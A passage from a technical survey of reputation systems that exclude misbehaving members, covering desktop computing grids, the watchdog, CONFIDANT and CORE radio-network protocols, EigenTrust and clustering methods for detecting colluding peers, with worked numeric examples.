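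Edenhofer and colleagues did not measure false exclusion, and their design made it unlikely because the manager acted only on incidents it had observed and altruistic agents accept every offer. Adaptive agents would have been a harder test because they sometimes refuse work when their queue is full. If an adaptive agent refused work once every 1,000 ticks and the manager counted each refusal as an incident, the agent would face the same risk as the sloppy agent in the calculation above, which is roughly 70% over the run with a 5,000-tick window and 10% random observation.

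The reported results also omit speedup, although the grid's purpose is fast processing. A sloppy agent that accepts 90% of its offers still does a lot of work for others. Excluding it ends its refusals but also removes that work, so more exclusions and shorter stays do not necessarily make the remaining agents better off.

### When honest agents stop trusting each other

Both strategies need reports that distinguish good agents from bad ones. Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues explain in *Defending Autonomous Agents Against Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems Using Norms* that an attack can destroy this distinction even if most agents are honest. When many freeriders join at once, the honest agents soon notice that the newcomers refuse all work, and refuse to work for them in return. The freeriders keep submitting work and give a bad rating to every agent that rejects it. This lowers the reputation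 of honest agents until they can no longer tell each other from freeriders.

The research group calls this a trust breakdown. It can happen without anyone lying, because the honest agents really did refuse the work. A refusal lowers an agent's reputation even when the agent refuses only to defend itself against a freerider.

Kantert and colleagues write that the grid usually takes significant time to return to normal. Kantert (2018), in *Guided Self-Organisation in Open Distributed Systems*, writes instead that every agent ends up working only for itself and that systems usually do not recover. A few freeriders acting independently do not cause this, because the other agents quickly stop dealing with them.

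The proposed remedy let an agent refuse a requester without penalty if the requester's reputation was below a threshold. Newcomers started with some reputation to help them find partners, so refusing them normally led to a bad rating. During an attack, an elected supervisor called the norm manager could raise the threshold above this starting reputation, so that other agents could turn newcomers away without harming their own reputation.

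To test the change, Kantert and colleagues added 100 freeriders, 100 egoists or 100 adaptive agents to a grid of 200 adaptive agents, and ran each setting 1,000 times. They counted attackers as isolated once their speedup had fallen to 1, and adaptive newcomers as integrated once they reached the speedup that such newcomers eventually achieved under the ordinary rule. The table gives average times in ticks.

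| Newcomers | Normal load, ordinary rule | Normal load, changed rule | Low load, ordinary rule | Low load, changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeriders, until isolated | 8,842 | 1,931 | not fully isolated by 145,000 | 8,038 |
| Egoists, until isolated | 3,034 | 1,609 | 41,178 | 1,600 |
| Adaptive agents, until integrated | 6,722 | 8,946 | 6,837 | 18,375 |

Under normal load, the change cut the time needed to isolate freeriders by 78%. It also made that time much more predictable, reducing the standard deviation from 17,597 ticks to 57. Under the ordinary rule, the standard deviation was about twice the average, so some runs must have taken far longer than average.

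The stricter rule made honest newcomers wait 33% longer under normal load and 169% longer under low load. This extra wait is in effect the "dues" that Friedman and Resnick describe. Kantert and colleagues therefore want the norm manager to apply the stricter rule only during attacks. In the experiment, the rule changed when the attack began, so the isolation times exclude any delay in detecting the attack.

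### Agents that alternate between good and bad conduct

Freeriders are easy to recognise because they refuse everything. In *Detecting and Isolating Inconsistently Behaving Agents using an Intelligent Control Loop*, Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues study "cunning" agents, which cooperate until their reputation reaches an upper limit, stop until it falls to a lower limit, and then cooperate again. They set both limits high enough that other agents keep treating them as good partners. Discounting old reports does not stop this steady cheating.

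The norm manager groups agents by the pattern of trust between them and looks for groups that resemble cunning agents. It then lets other agents refuse work from any agent whose ratings are inconsistent. The consistency measure is close to 1 if an agent's ratings are nearly all good or nearly all bad, and close to 0 if they are mixed. In the simulations, adaptive agents averaged 0.9999 and cunning agents 0.06, so a threshold of 0.8 separated them.

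An agent's consistency follows directly from its reputation, so it adds no new information about the agent. In this version of the grid, reputation is the sum of the ratings divided by the sum of their absolute values. The share of positive ratings, weighted by size, determines both reputation and consistency. For an agent with a positive reputation, requiring a consistency above 0.8 is therefore the same as requiring a reputation of about 0.9 or more.

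This stricter limit worked in the simulation because adaptive agents had almost perfect records. An honest agent with one bad rating in ten would fail the test, since its reputation would be 0.8 if all its ratings were the same size. The experiment included no such agents, so it gives little evidence about whether the limit would wrongly exclude honest agents.

Kantert and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times for 300,000 ticks. Each run had 100 adaptive agents, and runs with an attack also had 50 cunning agents. The norm manager detected the cunning agents in every attack run, on average at tick 24,920. To make comparison easier, the new rule always took effect at tick 100,000.

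Without attackers, adaptive agents had an average speedup of 11.74. Cunning agents reduced it to 5.29 and averaged 5.23 themselves while doing much less work. With the new rule, the adaptive agents' average rose to 6.75 and the cunning agents' fell to 2.49. Both averages include the 100,000 ticks before the rule took effect. By the end of every run, the cunning agents' speedup was below 1, so taking part no longer benefited them.

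### Marks that stay with the agent

Records can also be portable without a central database if each agent carries its own. Edenhofer and colleagues (2017) base such a system on ants, which recognise nestmates by a scent on their bodies. After a successful interaction, the agent that submitted the work gives the worker a digital mark with a value and a time. The submitter signs the mark with its private key, so the worker cannot change it, and includes the worker's public key, so no other agent can use it. Any agent considering the worker as a partner can ask for its recent marks, check the signatures and calculate a reputation.

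The system uses only positive marks, because an agent would have no reason to keep a negative one. An accused agent would delete any accusation it carried, so portable accusations must be stored elsewhere, such as with the managers of different communities or in a shared register. Agents can still remember their own bad experiences with a partner, but they cannot attach a record of those experiences to the partner.

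Edenhofer and colleagues compared the marks with a system in which reputation managers store both positive and negative ratings. Their simulations had 100 agents and lasted 300,000 ticks. Dishonest agents reversed their ratings, and dishonest reputation managers also reversed ratings. The researchers call this a worst case because in practice a dishonest manager might sometimes reverse a false rating and make it true again.

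When nearly all agents were honest, the system with reputation managers gave honest agents a higher speedup because it could record bad conduct. The system with marks did better once roughly 10% to 20% of agents were dishonest. In the experiment with dishonest egoists, the switch happened at about 11%. When more than a quarter of agents were dishonest, honest agents in the system with reputation managers would have been better off processing their work alone.

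The marks limit the damage from false criticism, because a liar can hurt an honest worker only by withholding praise. They do not stop bad agents from signing marks for each other. Edenhofer and colleagues left whitewashing and Sybil attacks for future work.

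## Radio networks that share warnings or only praise

The signed marks in the desktop grid carry only praise. About fifteen years earlier, designers of radio networks disagreed over whether members should also share criticism. Under CONFIDANT, a protocol from 2002, devices warn each other about bad conduct, while under CORE, from the same year, they pass on only good reports.

### Why a device drops other people's messages

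A mobile ad hoc network consists of devices that communicate by radio without base stations. Each device, or node, can reach only the nodes near it, so a message for a distant node has to pass through others. Sen (2010) writes in *A Survey on Reputation and Trust-Based Systems for Wireless Communication Networks* that such networks suit rescue work and disaster relief because people can set them up quickly. Some belong to an organisation that controls access, while others are open to anyone within range.

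Forwarding a packet, a small unit of data, uses battery power and processing time but brings the forwarding node no direct benefit. A selfish node therefore does best by sending its own packets and dropping other nodes' packets. It can either not reply when other nodes search for a route, or join the route and then drop the packets.

The protocols in this section were all designed around Dynamic Source Routing. A sender broadcasts a request for a route, and each node that passes the request on adds its own address. The destination returns the completed list, and the sender attaches it to every packet. Each node on the route can therefore see where its neighbour should send the packet next and check whether it does.

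### Listening to the next node

*Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Marti, Giuli and colleagues, 2000) describes a monitoring method called the watchdog. Suppose a packet travels from node S to node D through A, B and C. After passing the packet to B, A keeps a copy and listens for B to transmit it. If A hears the transmission, it deletes the copy. If A doesn't hear it within a time limit, it adds one to B's count of failures. Once that count passes a threshold, A reports B to S.

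A may hear nothing even though B forwarded the packet, because another transmission can collide with B's signal at A, or B can move out of A's range before forwarding. B may also fail to forward the packet because it is overloaded or broken. The threshold stops A from accusing B after one such incident.

The watchdog can also miss real misbehaviour. B can lower its transmission power so that A hears the packet but C doesn't. If B and C are working together, B can forward the packet to C and not report C for dropping it. B can also drop packets at a rate just below the threshold.

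S then uses A's report to choose routes through a companion method, the pathrater. Each node starts with a rating of 0.5, which rises by 0.01 every 200 milliseconds while the node is on a route in use, up to a maximum of 0.8. A node that the watchdog reports gets −100, which no amount of good conduct can outweigh. A route's rating is the average of its nodes' ratings, so a route with one reported node and four at the maximum gets −19.4, and S avoids it if it has another route.

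Marti and colleagues simulated 50 nodes for 200 seconds in a square 670 metres on each side. When no node misbehaved, about 95% of packets arrived. When 40% of nodes dropped every data packet they should have forwarded, more than 80% still arrived on average, up to 27% more than without the two methods. Much of the gain came from searching for new routes whenever all known ones contained a suspected node. When the nodes moved constantly, these searches helped double routing traffic from 12% to 24% of data traffic.

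Even with no misbehaving nodes, the watchdogs produced an average of 111 false reports per run when the nodes moved constantly and 39 when they paused for a minute between journeys. These mistakes hardly affected delivery, partly because a node that keeps moving out of range or suffering collisions is a poor relay anyway. They also did little harm to honest nodes, because a reported node lost only its work as a relay and other nodes still forwarded its packets. A selfish node therefore benefited from being reported, since it no longer had to relay packets for others.

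### CONFIDANT: warn others and refuse service

Buchegger and Le Boudec (2002), in *Performance Analysis of the CONFIDANT Protocol*, object that the pathrater rewards bad nodes in this way. Their alternative, CONFIDANT, draws on the biologist Richard Dawkins's example of birds that pick parasites off each other's heads. "Grudgers" help any bird once but never again help one that failed to return the favour. In a large population this is slow, because every grudger must be cheated by every cheat before it knows them all. CONFIDANT is meant to speed this up by letting nodes learn from what they overhear and what other nodes tell them.

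Each node has a monitor that listens to its neighbours, much as the watchdog does. When the monitor detects a suspicious event, the node lowers the neighbour's rating only if such events have happened more often than a threshold, which should be high enough to rule out chance collisions. The node gives the most weight to its own experience, less to what it has overheard happening to others, and the least to what others have reported.

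If the rating becomes intolerable, the node deletes every stored route through the offender and looks for others. It also ignores the offender's route requests and refuses to forward its packets. The offender no longer serves as a relay and loses the use of the network.

The node also sends an ALARM message, which lists the accused node, the reporter, the type of violation, the number of occurrences, and whether the sender observed them itself. The receiving node's trust manager checks how much the node trusts the reporter. An ALARM from a fully trusted reporter is sufficient evidence, and so are matching ALARMs from several partly trusted reporters whose trust adds up to full trust. The receiver then updates its own rating of the accused node and isolates that node if the rating has become intolerable.

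CONFIDANT's ALARM messages are accusations. Its ratings record only bad conduct, so they are closer to a weighted count of accusations than to an average. Buchegger and Le Boudec chose this design because they expected misbehaviour to be the exception. They suggested removing entries after a period of good behaviour so that wrongly accused nodes could return, but left the details for later.

They simulated nodes in a square with one-kilometre sides for 900 seconds. The table gives the average number of packets that malicious nodes dropped on purpose when about a third of the nodes were malicious.

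| Network | Ordinary routing | With CONFIDANT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes, always moving | 552 | 31 |
| 10 nodes, pausing for 600 seconds | 1,309 | 59 |
| 50 nodes, always moving | 2,836 | 119 |
| 50 nodes, pausing for 600 seconds | 1,354 | 6 |

When 15 of the 50 nodes in a busier network were malicious, they dropped less than 3% of packets with CONFIDANT and around 70% without it. ALARM messages made up less than 3% of control traffic. When the nodes moved constantly, about 80% of packets arrived even without malicious nodes, and CONFIDANT kept delivery near that level until 40% of nodes were malicious. Delivery was only slightly worse at 60%. At 90%, CONFIDANT no longer helped because too few nodes were honest to route around the malicious ones.

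These results come from almost ideal conditions for shared warnings. Every honest node counted as the sender's friend and told it about dropped packets, and no node lied. In a real network, users would have to set up friend lists in advance, which is difficult among strangers. Buchegger and Le Boudec also did not measure how often CONFIDANT isolated honest nodes. Mistakes like those of Marti and colleagues' watchdogs would do more harm in CONFIDANT, because an honest node that others wrongly suspect can no longer send its own packets.

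### CORE: keep criticism private

Michiardi and Molva (2002), in *CORE*, also refuse service to selfish nodes but do not let nodes share criticism. Each node calculates three kinds of reputation for the others:

- Subjective reputation comes from the node's own observations, each rated between −1 and 1.
- Indirect reputation comes from other nodes and can only be positive.
- Functional reputation covers one task, such as forwarding packets or helping to find routes.

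The overall score adds the subjective and indirect reputation for each task and weights the tasks by importance:

R = w₁(s₁ + i₁) + w₂(s₂ + i₂)

where s is the subjective and i the indirect reputation for a task, and w is the weight of that task. A node with a negative score gets no service.

Nodes share praise through the replies to successful requests. When a destination returns a route, for example, its reply lists the nodes that helped to find it, and every node that receives the list raises the indirect reputation of the nodes on it. If a node's watchdog detects that a neighbour has failed to cooperate, only that node lowers the neighbour's score. Positive scores also fall over time, so a node can't keep its good standing if it switches on only when it wants to send something.

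CORE gives older observations more weight than recent ones, the reverse of the forgetting factor in the beta reputation system. This protects a node that has a temporary bad connection or a low battery. But it also lets a node with a good record misbehave for longer before its score turns negative.

The 2002 paper contains no simulation of CORE. *Mécanismes de sécurité et de coopération entre nœuds d'un réseaux mobile* (Michiardi, 2006) reports simulations in which selfish nodes always dropped packets and nodes shared no reports, not even praise. Punishment was 80% to 100% effective, and honest nodes used up to 24% less energy with CORE. Doubling the number of recent observations behind each score cut false positives from 2% to 0.2%. Michiardi gives no detection times, so it is unclear how much this slowed detection.

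*Analysis of Coalition Formation and Cooperation Strategies in Mobile Ad hoc Networks*, by Michiardi and Molva, compares CORE with tit-for-tat, in which a node copies whatever its partner did last. The two are equivalent if nodes always observe each other correctly. When collisions cause observation errors, CORE is more stable because one error does not immediately lead to retaliation. This advantage comes from averaging a node's own observations and would exist without any sharing.

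### False accusations or false praise

Shared warnings let an honest node avoid a bad one it has never encountered. In a network of 35 honest and 15 bad nodes without shared warnings, each honest node has to discover every bad node itself, by losing packets or by overhearing, which takes 525 discoveries in total. With warnings, one discovery per bad node could in principle be enough, reducing the total to 15.

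Warnings that spread quickly also help liars. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2003) acknowledge in *A Robust Reputation System for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* that in the original CONFIDANT, one trusted node or a large enough group of colluders could get an honest node isolated with false accusations. Marti and colleagues had argued that the sender would notice a false accusation. Suppose sender S reaches destination D through A and then B, and A falsely reports that B drops packets. D's replies still reach S through A, which shows that the packets arrived. If A also blocks the replies, B can report A. However, this check works only against a single liar, not a group of colluders, and only when replies return by the same route.

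When nodes share only praise, slander is impossible because no node accepts criticism from another. Michiardi and Molva argue that nodes also have no reason to lie about others, since a selfish node gains nothing by praising strangers. They explicitly assume that bad nodes do not collude, because colluding nodes could praise each other.

An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose that forwarding has a weight of 0.7 and finding routes 0.3. A node helps to find routes but often drops packets, so its neighbour gives it a subjective reputation of −0.6 for forwarding. Its indirect reputation is 0.2 for forwarding and 0.8 for finding routes, which gives

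0.7 × (−0.6 + 0.2) + 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.04

The neighbour has seen the node drop packets and refuses to serve it. If an accomplice's praise then raises the node's indirect reputation for forwarding from 0.2 to 0.4, the node's score rises to 0.10 and the neighbour serves it again.

A lack of praise also doesn't work well as a warning. Buchegger and Le Boudec point out that in a system with only positive reports, a misbehaving node looks the same as a new one, so nodes can't avoid misbehaving nodes without also avoiding newcomers.

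*Observation-based Cooperation Enforcement in Ad hoc Networks* describes another option, OCEAN, in which nodes share nothing and judge their neighbours only by direct observation. Michiardi reached a similar view after his simulations, and called distributing reputation "worthless and unreliable". A selfish node depends on its immediate neighbours to forward its packets, and they can observe and punish it before distant nodes know about it. The case for sharing is stronger when nodes move often, because an offender then keeps meeting neighbours that have never observed it.

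### Ignoring reports that differ too much

In *Coping with False Accusations in Misbehavior Reputation Systems for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (2003), Buchegger and Le Boudec argue that banning shared reports has more drawbacks than allowing them and filtering out the lies. In their revised version of CONFIDANT, nodes share both good and bad observations. In the simulations, each node sent its neighbours a summary of its own observations every ten seconds. Nodes never pass on what they have heard from others, so a rumour can't spread as if each node had seen the event.

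A node's record of another has two numbers, α for misbehaviour and β for good behaviour. Both start at 1, and α/(α + β) is the estimated chance that the other node will misbehave, so unlike in the beta formula earlier, a high value is bad. When a node with its own rating (α′, β′) of some subject receives a report (α, β) about it, it applies the deviation test. The report fails if

|α/(α + β) − α′/(α′ + β′)| ≥ d

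where d is the largest difference that the node tolerates. If the report passes, the node multiplies α and β by a small weight w and adds them to its own totals.

For example, let d be 0.5 and w be 0.1. A node has seen a neighbour forward 18 packets and drop two, so its rating is (3, 19) and its estimate of the neighbour's drop rate is 3/22, or 0.14. A liar claims to have seen 14 packets dropped and four forwarded, so its report is (15, 5), or 0.75. The difference is 0.61, which exceeds d, so the node ignores the report. A subtler liar claims nine of each, or (10, 10), which gives 0.5. The difference is now 0.36, so the node accepts the report, but weighting it by w raises the estimate only to 4/24, or 0.17.

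The test protects a subject much less if the receiver has never observed it. The subject's rating is then (1, 1), which gives an estimate of 0.5, and every report passes when d is 0.5. The liar's report of (15, 5) would raise the estimate to 0.63, so a node that tolerates only estimates below 0.5 would isolate the subject after this one report. A smaller d would block the lie, but it would also block a true warning of the same strength, and nodes share reports mainly to warn each other about strangers.

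Each node keeps a separate trust rating for every reporter, based on how often that reporter's reports fail the test. If the share of failures is low enough, the node accepts the reporter's reports even when they fail. This lets through early warnings that a trusted node has turned bad, which the test alone would block.

A patient liar can exploit this exception. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004), in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, describe an attacker that gains trust by repeating what others say before it starts to lie. They expect this attack to do limited damage because old trust fades and because the attacker, by repeating accurate reports, strengthens the ratings it will later contradict.

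Under these rules, this may not always be enough. Suppose that a node trusts reporters whose estimated share of failures is below 0.25, and that the liar in the example first sends ten reports that pass the test. It can then send its (15, 5) report repeatedly. The first three copies fail the test, but the node accepts them because it trusts the liar. They raise the node's estimate for the honest neighbour to 0.27, close enough to the reported 0.75 for further copies to pass. The sixteenth copy brings the estimate to 0.5, and the node isolates the neighbour.

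This calculation ignores discounting and assumes the node makes no observations of its own in the meantime. If the node saw the neighbour forward just two packets between consecutive lies, the estimate would stay below 0.4. The filter therefore depends on regular first-hand evidence, which nodes can't collect in networks where contacts are too short to build up a score.

In Buchegger and Le Boudec's system, a node whose reports fail the test only loses influence. Other nodes keep forwarding its packets as long as it forwards theirs. The first node to notice an offender will always disagree with the others, so isolating nodes for disagreement would discourage the reports that the system needs most.

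### What the experiments with liars showed

In the 2003 simulations, Buchegger and Le Boudec compared nodes that used others' reports with nodes that relied only on their own observations. They measured how long it took for every normal node to recognise a given offender. Using reports made detection significantly faster on average, even when half the nodes lied by reversing their ratings. The gain was larger for the offenders that took longest to detect. The exact times are hard to read from the charts.

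The filter also produced fewer false positives (normal nodes classified as misbehaving) and false negatives (misbehaving nodes classified as normal) than accepting every report. With the filter on, neither changed much as the share of liars rose from 10% to 50% and then 90%. The low weight of 0.1 for others' reports probably contributed, because it helps keep lies below the level at which Mundinger and Le Boudec found they start to have an effect.

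The deviation test easily catches reversed ratings, however, because they differ so much from the truth. The simulations did not include liars that stay just within the limit or build up trust before lying.

Misbehaviour was also constant, so the simulations did not show how quickly the system catches a node that turns bad. The discount factor was 0.999 per observation, so a neighbour that isolates nodes at an estimate of 0.5 would isolate a node with a long perfect record only after that node dropped 693 packets in a row.

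Discounting alone does not bring back a wrongly isolated node, although Buchegger and Le Boudec intend it to. When a node has no new evidence about another, it regularly multiplies both α and β by the discount factor. This leaves α/(α + β) unchanged, so the isolated node's rating stays just as bad. Any new observation then counts for more, but another node still has to give the isolated node another chance or receive a good report about it.

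## File-sharing networks that rank peers by trust

CORE prevents slander by letting nodes pass on only praise. EigenTrust, a reputation method for file-sharing networks, has a similar effect. Peers count both good and bad experiences, but the calculation turns every negative score into zero, so no peer accuses another. Each peer ends up with one number that the whole network uses.

Peers in a file-sharing network download files directly from one another. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a way to stop malicious peers that answer almost any search with a fake or broken file. The method identifies the peers rather than the files, because a malicious peer can produce a virtually unlimited number of fakes.

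### From downloads to a global score

Peer i's local score for peer j is the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones:

sᵢⱼ = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j)

These raw scores would be easy to abuse, because a liar could give an accomplice a score of a million. EigenTrust therefore sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

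Each peer now has one unit of trust to share out, however many files it has downloaded.

A peer's global trust is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the giver's own global trust. Everyone's value depends on everyone else's, so the calculation repeats until the values settle:

t⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − a) Cᵀ t⁽ᵏ⁾ + a p

The list t holds the global trust values after each round, and multiplying it by Cᵀ adds up the trust each peer receives from the others. The list p divides one unit of trust among a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers and first users, and assigns zero to everyone else. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that goes to the pre-trusted peers in every round, regardless of how other peers rate them. The calculation also starts from p, and a peer that trusts nobody is treated as trusting the pre-trusted peers.

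In an invented network of four peers, A is pre-trusted, B and C are honest, and D sends fake files. A's local scores are 6 for B, 2 for C and −3 for D, so A gives 0.75 of its trust to B, 0.25 to C and none to D. B and C have also received bad files from D, and each divides its trust equally between the other two honest peers. With a = 0.2, the trust values change as follows.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
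|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Settled | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0 |

In round 2, for example, A receives half of B's 0.60 and half of C's 0.20, for a total of 0.40. Multiplying by 0.8 and adding A's guaranteed 0.2 gives 0.52. D's opinions have no effect because D has no trust to pass on. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the values settled in fewer than ten rounds.

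A peer could lie about its own global trust, so several other peers calculate it instead. The network picks them by applying hash functions to the identifier of the peer being rated, and a majority vote settles any disagreement.

### What the pre-trusted peers do

Suppose that D has an accomplice, E, and that each gives the other all its trust. Without pre-trusted peers, any trust that reaches the pair stays there, so even one honest peer that regularly gives D a small share would eventually lose everything to them. With pre-trusted peers, a fraction a of the pair's trust drains away in each round. If x is the trust that flows in from honest peers, the pair's total settles at

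x (1 − a) / a

With a = 0.2, this is four times what honest peers give them, and with a = 0.05 it is 19 times. A larger a therefore limits colluders more, but it also makes the ranking depend more on the people who chose the pre-trusted peers. Kamvar and colleagues warn that no pre-trusted peer must belong to a colluding group, but they leave open how to choose these peers.

The guaranteed share also raises the pre-trusted peers' own scores. In the four-peer example, B would rank above A, by 0.39 to 0.33, if *a* were zero. Marcianò (2024), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, objects that EigenTrust favours pre-trusted agents regardless of how reliable they are. In the original simulations, pre-trusted peers had above-average scores but seldom the highest.

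### A cheat and a newcomer both score zero

If a newcomer joins the four-peer network, its global trust is zero because nobody has downloaded anything from it. D's score is also zero, although three peers have reported bad files from D. Sending more fake files can't lower D's score, and other peers can't tell from the scores which of the two to avoid. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the normalisation loses this distinction.

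Positive scores do not offer a natural cutoff for excluding peers either, because a global trust value only measures a peer relative to the others. The beta score described earlier instead estimates the chance that a peer will behave well. Global trust values add up to 1, so the average is 0.25 among four peers but 0.001 among 1,000, where a cutoff of 0.1 would exclude at least 990 peers. A peer's score can also fall because others have become more popular.

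EigenTrust therefore doesn't exclude anyone. When several peers offer a file, the downloading peer chooses one with probability proportional to its global trust, except that 10% of the time it chooses a peer with zero trust. If B, C, D and the newcomer all offer A a file, A chooses B about 55% of the time, C 35%, and D and the newcomer 5% each. If the file is fake, A removes that peer from the list for this search and chooses again.

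The 10% gives honest newcomers a way to earn trust, but D can use it indefinitely. D gains nothing from whitewashing, since a new name would also start at zero. But a Sybil attacker could fill the zero-trust group with thousands of identities and leave honest newcomers almost no chance of being chosen. Kamvar and colleagues propose making it harder to join, for example by requiring newcomers to solve a puzzle that a computer cannot.

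The local score also rewards volume. A peer that sends someone 60 good files and 40 fakes earns a score of 20, twice as much as one that sends 10 good files and no fakes. In a five-peer example from *Absolute Trust* (Awasthi and Singh, 2016), the lowest-ranked peer has two ratings of 0.6. Three of the peers ranked above it have four ratings each, none higher than 0.5.

Their alternative averages a peer's ratings, weighted by each rater's own trust score, and then adjusts the average for how trustworthy those raters are overall. The result stays on the same scale as the ratings, for instance 1 to 10, so members could set a minimum score. This would help when every peer offering a file is malicious, because a ranking only shows which of them is the least bad. The method needs no pre-trusted peers, but by its formula, two colluders whom nobody else has rated would get the highest possible score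 by giving each other tens.

### Experiments with malicious peers

Kamvar and colleagues simulated 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added enough malicious peers to make up as much as 70% of the network. The malicious peers linked to the ten best-connected peers and answered a large share of searches. Good peers mistakenly sent a fake file 5% of the time.

In simulations where malicious peers acted separately and sent only fake files, about 10% of downloads were fake with EigenTrust, mostly because good peers made mistakes. Forming a ring, in which each malicious peer gave all its trust to the next, hardly helped them. With 40% of peers in the ring, about 87% of downloads were fake when peers chose sources at random and about 10% when they used EigenTrust. After the first simulation cycle (the period between two calculations of global trust), the ring's members already had much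 less trust than good peers. Without pre-trusted peers, the ring would have raised its members' scores considerably.

These results assume that peers calculate the trust values correctly. A colluding group with more than 40% of the network could also corrupt the majority votes that protect the calculation.

In a network of 53 good and 20 malicious peers using EigenTrust, the malicious peers did the most damage when they sent authentic files half the time, which made 28% of downloads fake. Peers that send mostly fakes eventually lose all their positive local scores, but those that send slightly more good files than bad can keep theirs. EigenTrust also offers no protection against a peer that sends a virus once in every 100 downloads, since that peer still gains a net 98 points from those downloads.

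Colluders could also divide the work between spies, which sent only authentic files, and accomplices, which sent only fakes and received all the trust the spies earned. With this method, the group needed about 400 authentic uploads to get 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each malicious peer mixed good and bad files. Spies succeed because EigenTrust is based on the assumption that peers that share good files also give honest opinions.

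*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) describes RepuLink, a system meant to hold members responsible for those they endorse. Members endorse each other separately from rating their interactions, and a newcomer's starting reputation depends on the reputations of its endorsers. When a member receives bad ratings, its endorsers lose reputation, their own endorsers lose less, and so on. If the penalty halves at each step and each member endorses only one other, a penalty signal of 0.8 means the direct endorser loses 0.4 and the next one loses 0.2.

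Bad conduct therefore still has consequences, even though RepuLink, like EigenTrust, sets negative local scores to zero. The member that misbehaved also loses some of its endorsers' confidence, which distinguishes it from a newcomer with the same endorsers. But penalties pass only through endorsements, so a spy that gave its accomplices good ratings without endorsing them would not be penalized.

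The EigenTrust experiments measure fake downloads rather than isolation. They don't show how many honest peers lost most of their requests because of a low score. They also leave out the early part of each run, before the results settled, which would include most of the time it takes to isolate an offender.

### Separating several colluding groups

Measuring false exclusions requires turning the ranking into a decision about each agent. Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues argue in *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents* (2024) that EigenTrust, used this way, flags many honest agents when several groups collude independently. Honest agents that perform poorly also have low reputations, so a low score alone does not identify a colluder.

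In their simulations, these mistakes came from ER-EigenTrust, their own extension of the 2003 algorithm. ER-EigenTrust looks for colluders directly in the table of who trusts whom, whereas the 2003 algorithm flags nobody. In *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures*, Marcianò describes a forerunner of ER-EigenTrust that looks for pairs of agents that trust each other highly and about equally but receive little trust from anyone else.

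His example shows how the calculation can flag honest agents too. Among 12 agents, two colluding pairs give their partners trust of about 0.9, and each colluder receives between 0.02 and 0.03 in total from everyone else. Five unpopular honest agents receive between 0.20 and 0.29 in total. The final step flags every agent whose total trust, excluding trust from close partners, is below a limit. A limit of 0.1 flags exactly the four colluders, but 0.3 would also flag the five honest agents.

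Cotronei and colleagues' new method first sorts agents into groups. It calculates a similarity for each pair from the trust a that the first agent places in the second and the trust b that the second places in the first:

similarity = (a + b) / (2 × (0.1 + |a − b|))

Two agents that both give 0.9 have a similarity of 9, whereas a pair that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a similarity of only 0.56. Spectral clustering, a standard technique, then uses these similarities to represent each agent as a point in a space with few dimensions, where similar agents lie close together. It then divides the points into clusters.

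Honest friends can be as similar as colluders, so the method next compares the clusters' average reputations. It removes every cluster whose average is at or below a threshold, recalculates the remaining agents' reputations, and repeats until no such cluster is left.

In an example with eight agents, the four clusters are pairs with average reputations of 0.20, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.12. With a threshold of 0.11, the method removes the pair at 0.06. The other averages then become 0.25, 0.10 and 0.14, so it also removes the colluding pair at 0.10 and stops. Before the first removal, this second colluding pair and an honest pair both averaged 0.12, so a threshold of 0.13 would have removed them together.

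Marcianò gives detailed results for both methods in simulated networks of 100 to 10,000 agents. The table shows some of his detection rates as approximate numbers of agents.

| Network | Colluders | Caught by ER-EigenTrust | Honest agents it flagged | Caught by clustering | Honest agents it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents | 5 | 5 | 33 | 5 | 0 |
| 1,000 agents | 100 | 100 | 300 | 96 | 0 |
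| 10,000 agents | 500 | 500 | 2,800 | 500 | 60 |
| 10,000 agents | 2,000 | 2,000 | 670 | 740 | 60 |
| 10,000 agents | 2,500 | 2,500 | 750 | 1,850 | 60 |

ER-EigenTrust caught every colluder in every setting, but in the first three rows it also flagged about a third of the honest agents. Clustering flagged fewer than 1% of honest agents. However, it missed 63% of the colluders when 2,000 of 10,000 agents colluded, although Cotronei and colleagues write that it remains as effective as EigenTrust at detecting malicious agents. Clustering was also slower, taking around 1,700 seconds, compared with just over 100 for ER-EigenTrust.

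Clustering does not need a list of pre-trusted agents, but it needs three other inputs:

- a central table of how much every agent trusts every other
- the number of clusters to form
- the reputation threshold below which a cluster counts as colluding

An administrator chooses the threshold, and because reputations add up to 1, the right value depends on the size of the network. The researchers chose the number of clusters by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the best results. An administrator who does not already know which peers are colluding could not choose it this way, so clustering would probably do worse in practice than in the table.

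For large networks, Cotronei and colleagues suggest setting the number of clusters close to the logarithm of the number of agents, which is about nine for 10,000 agents. The average cluster would then have more than 1,000 members, so a small colluding group might share a cluster with many honest agents.

The trust table would also be much emptier in a real file-sharing network, where most peers have never dealt with each other. Marcianò expects ER-EigenTrust to perform worse in such sparse networks. Clustering relies on the same table, and the researchers have so far tested clustering only in simulations.

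## Sensor networks: voting a node out, re-electing it, or leaving with it

A sensor network consists of many cheap radio devices, called nodes, scattered over an area, for instance to detect movement on a battlefield. An enemy can pick up a node, read out its secret keys and replace it with a device that passes for the original. Unlike the networks that the clustering method is meant for, a sensor network often has to exclude a member without an administrator nearby.

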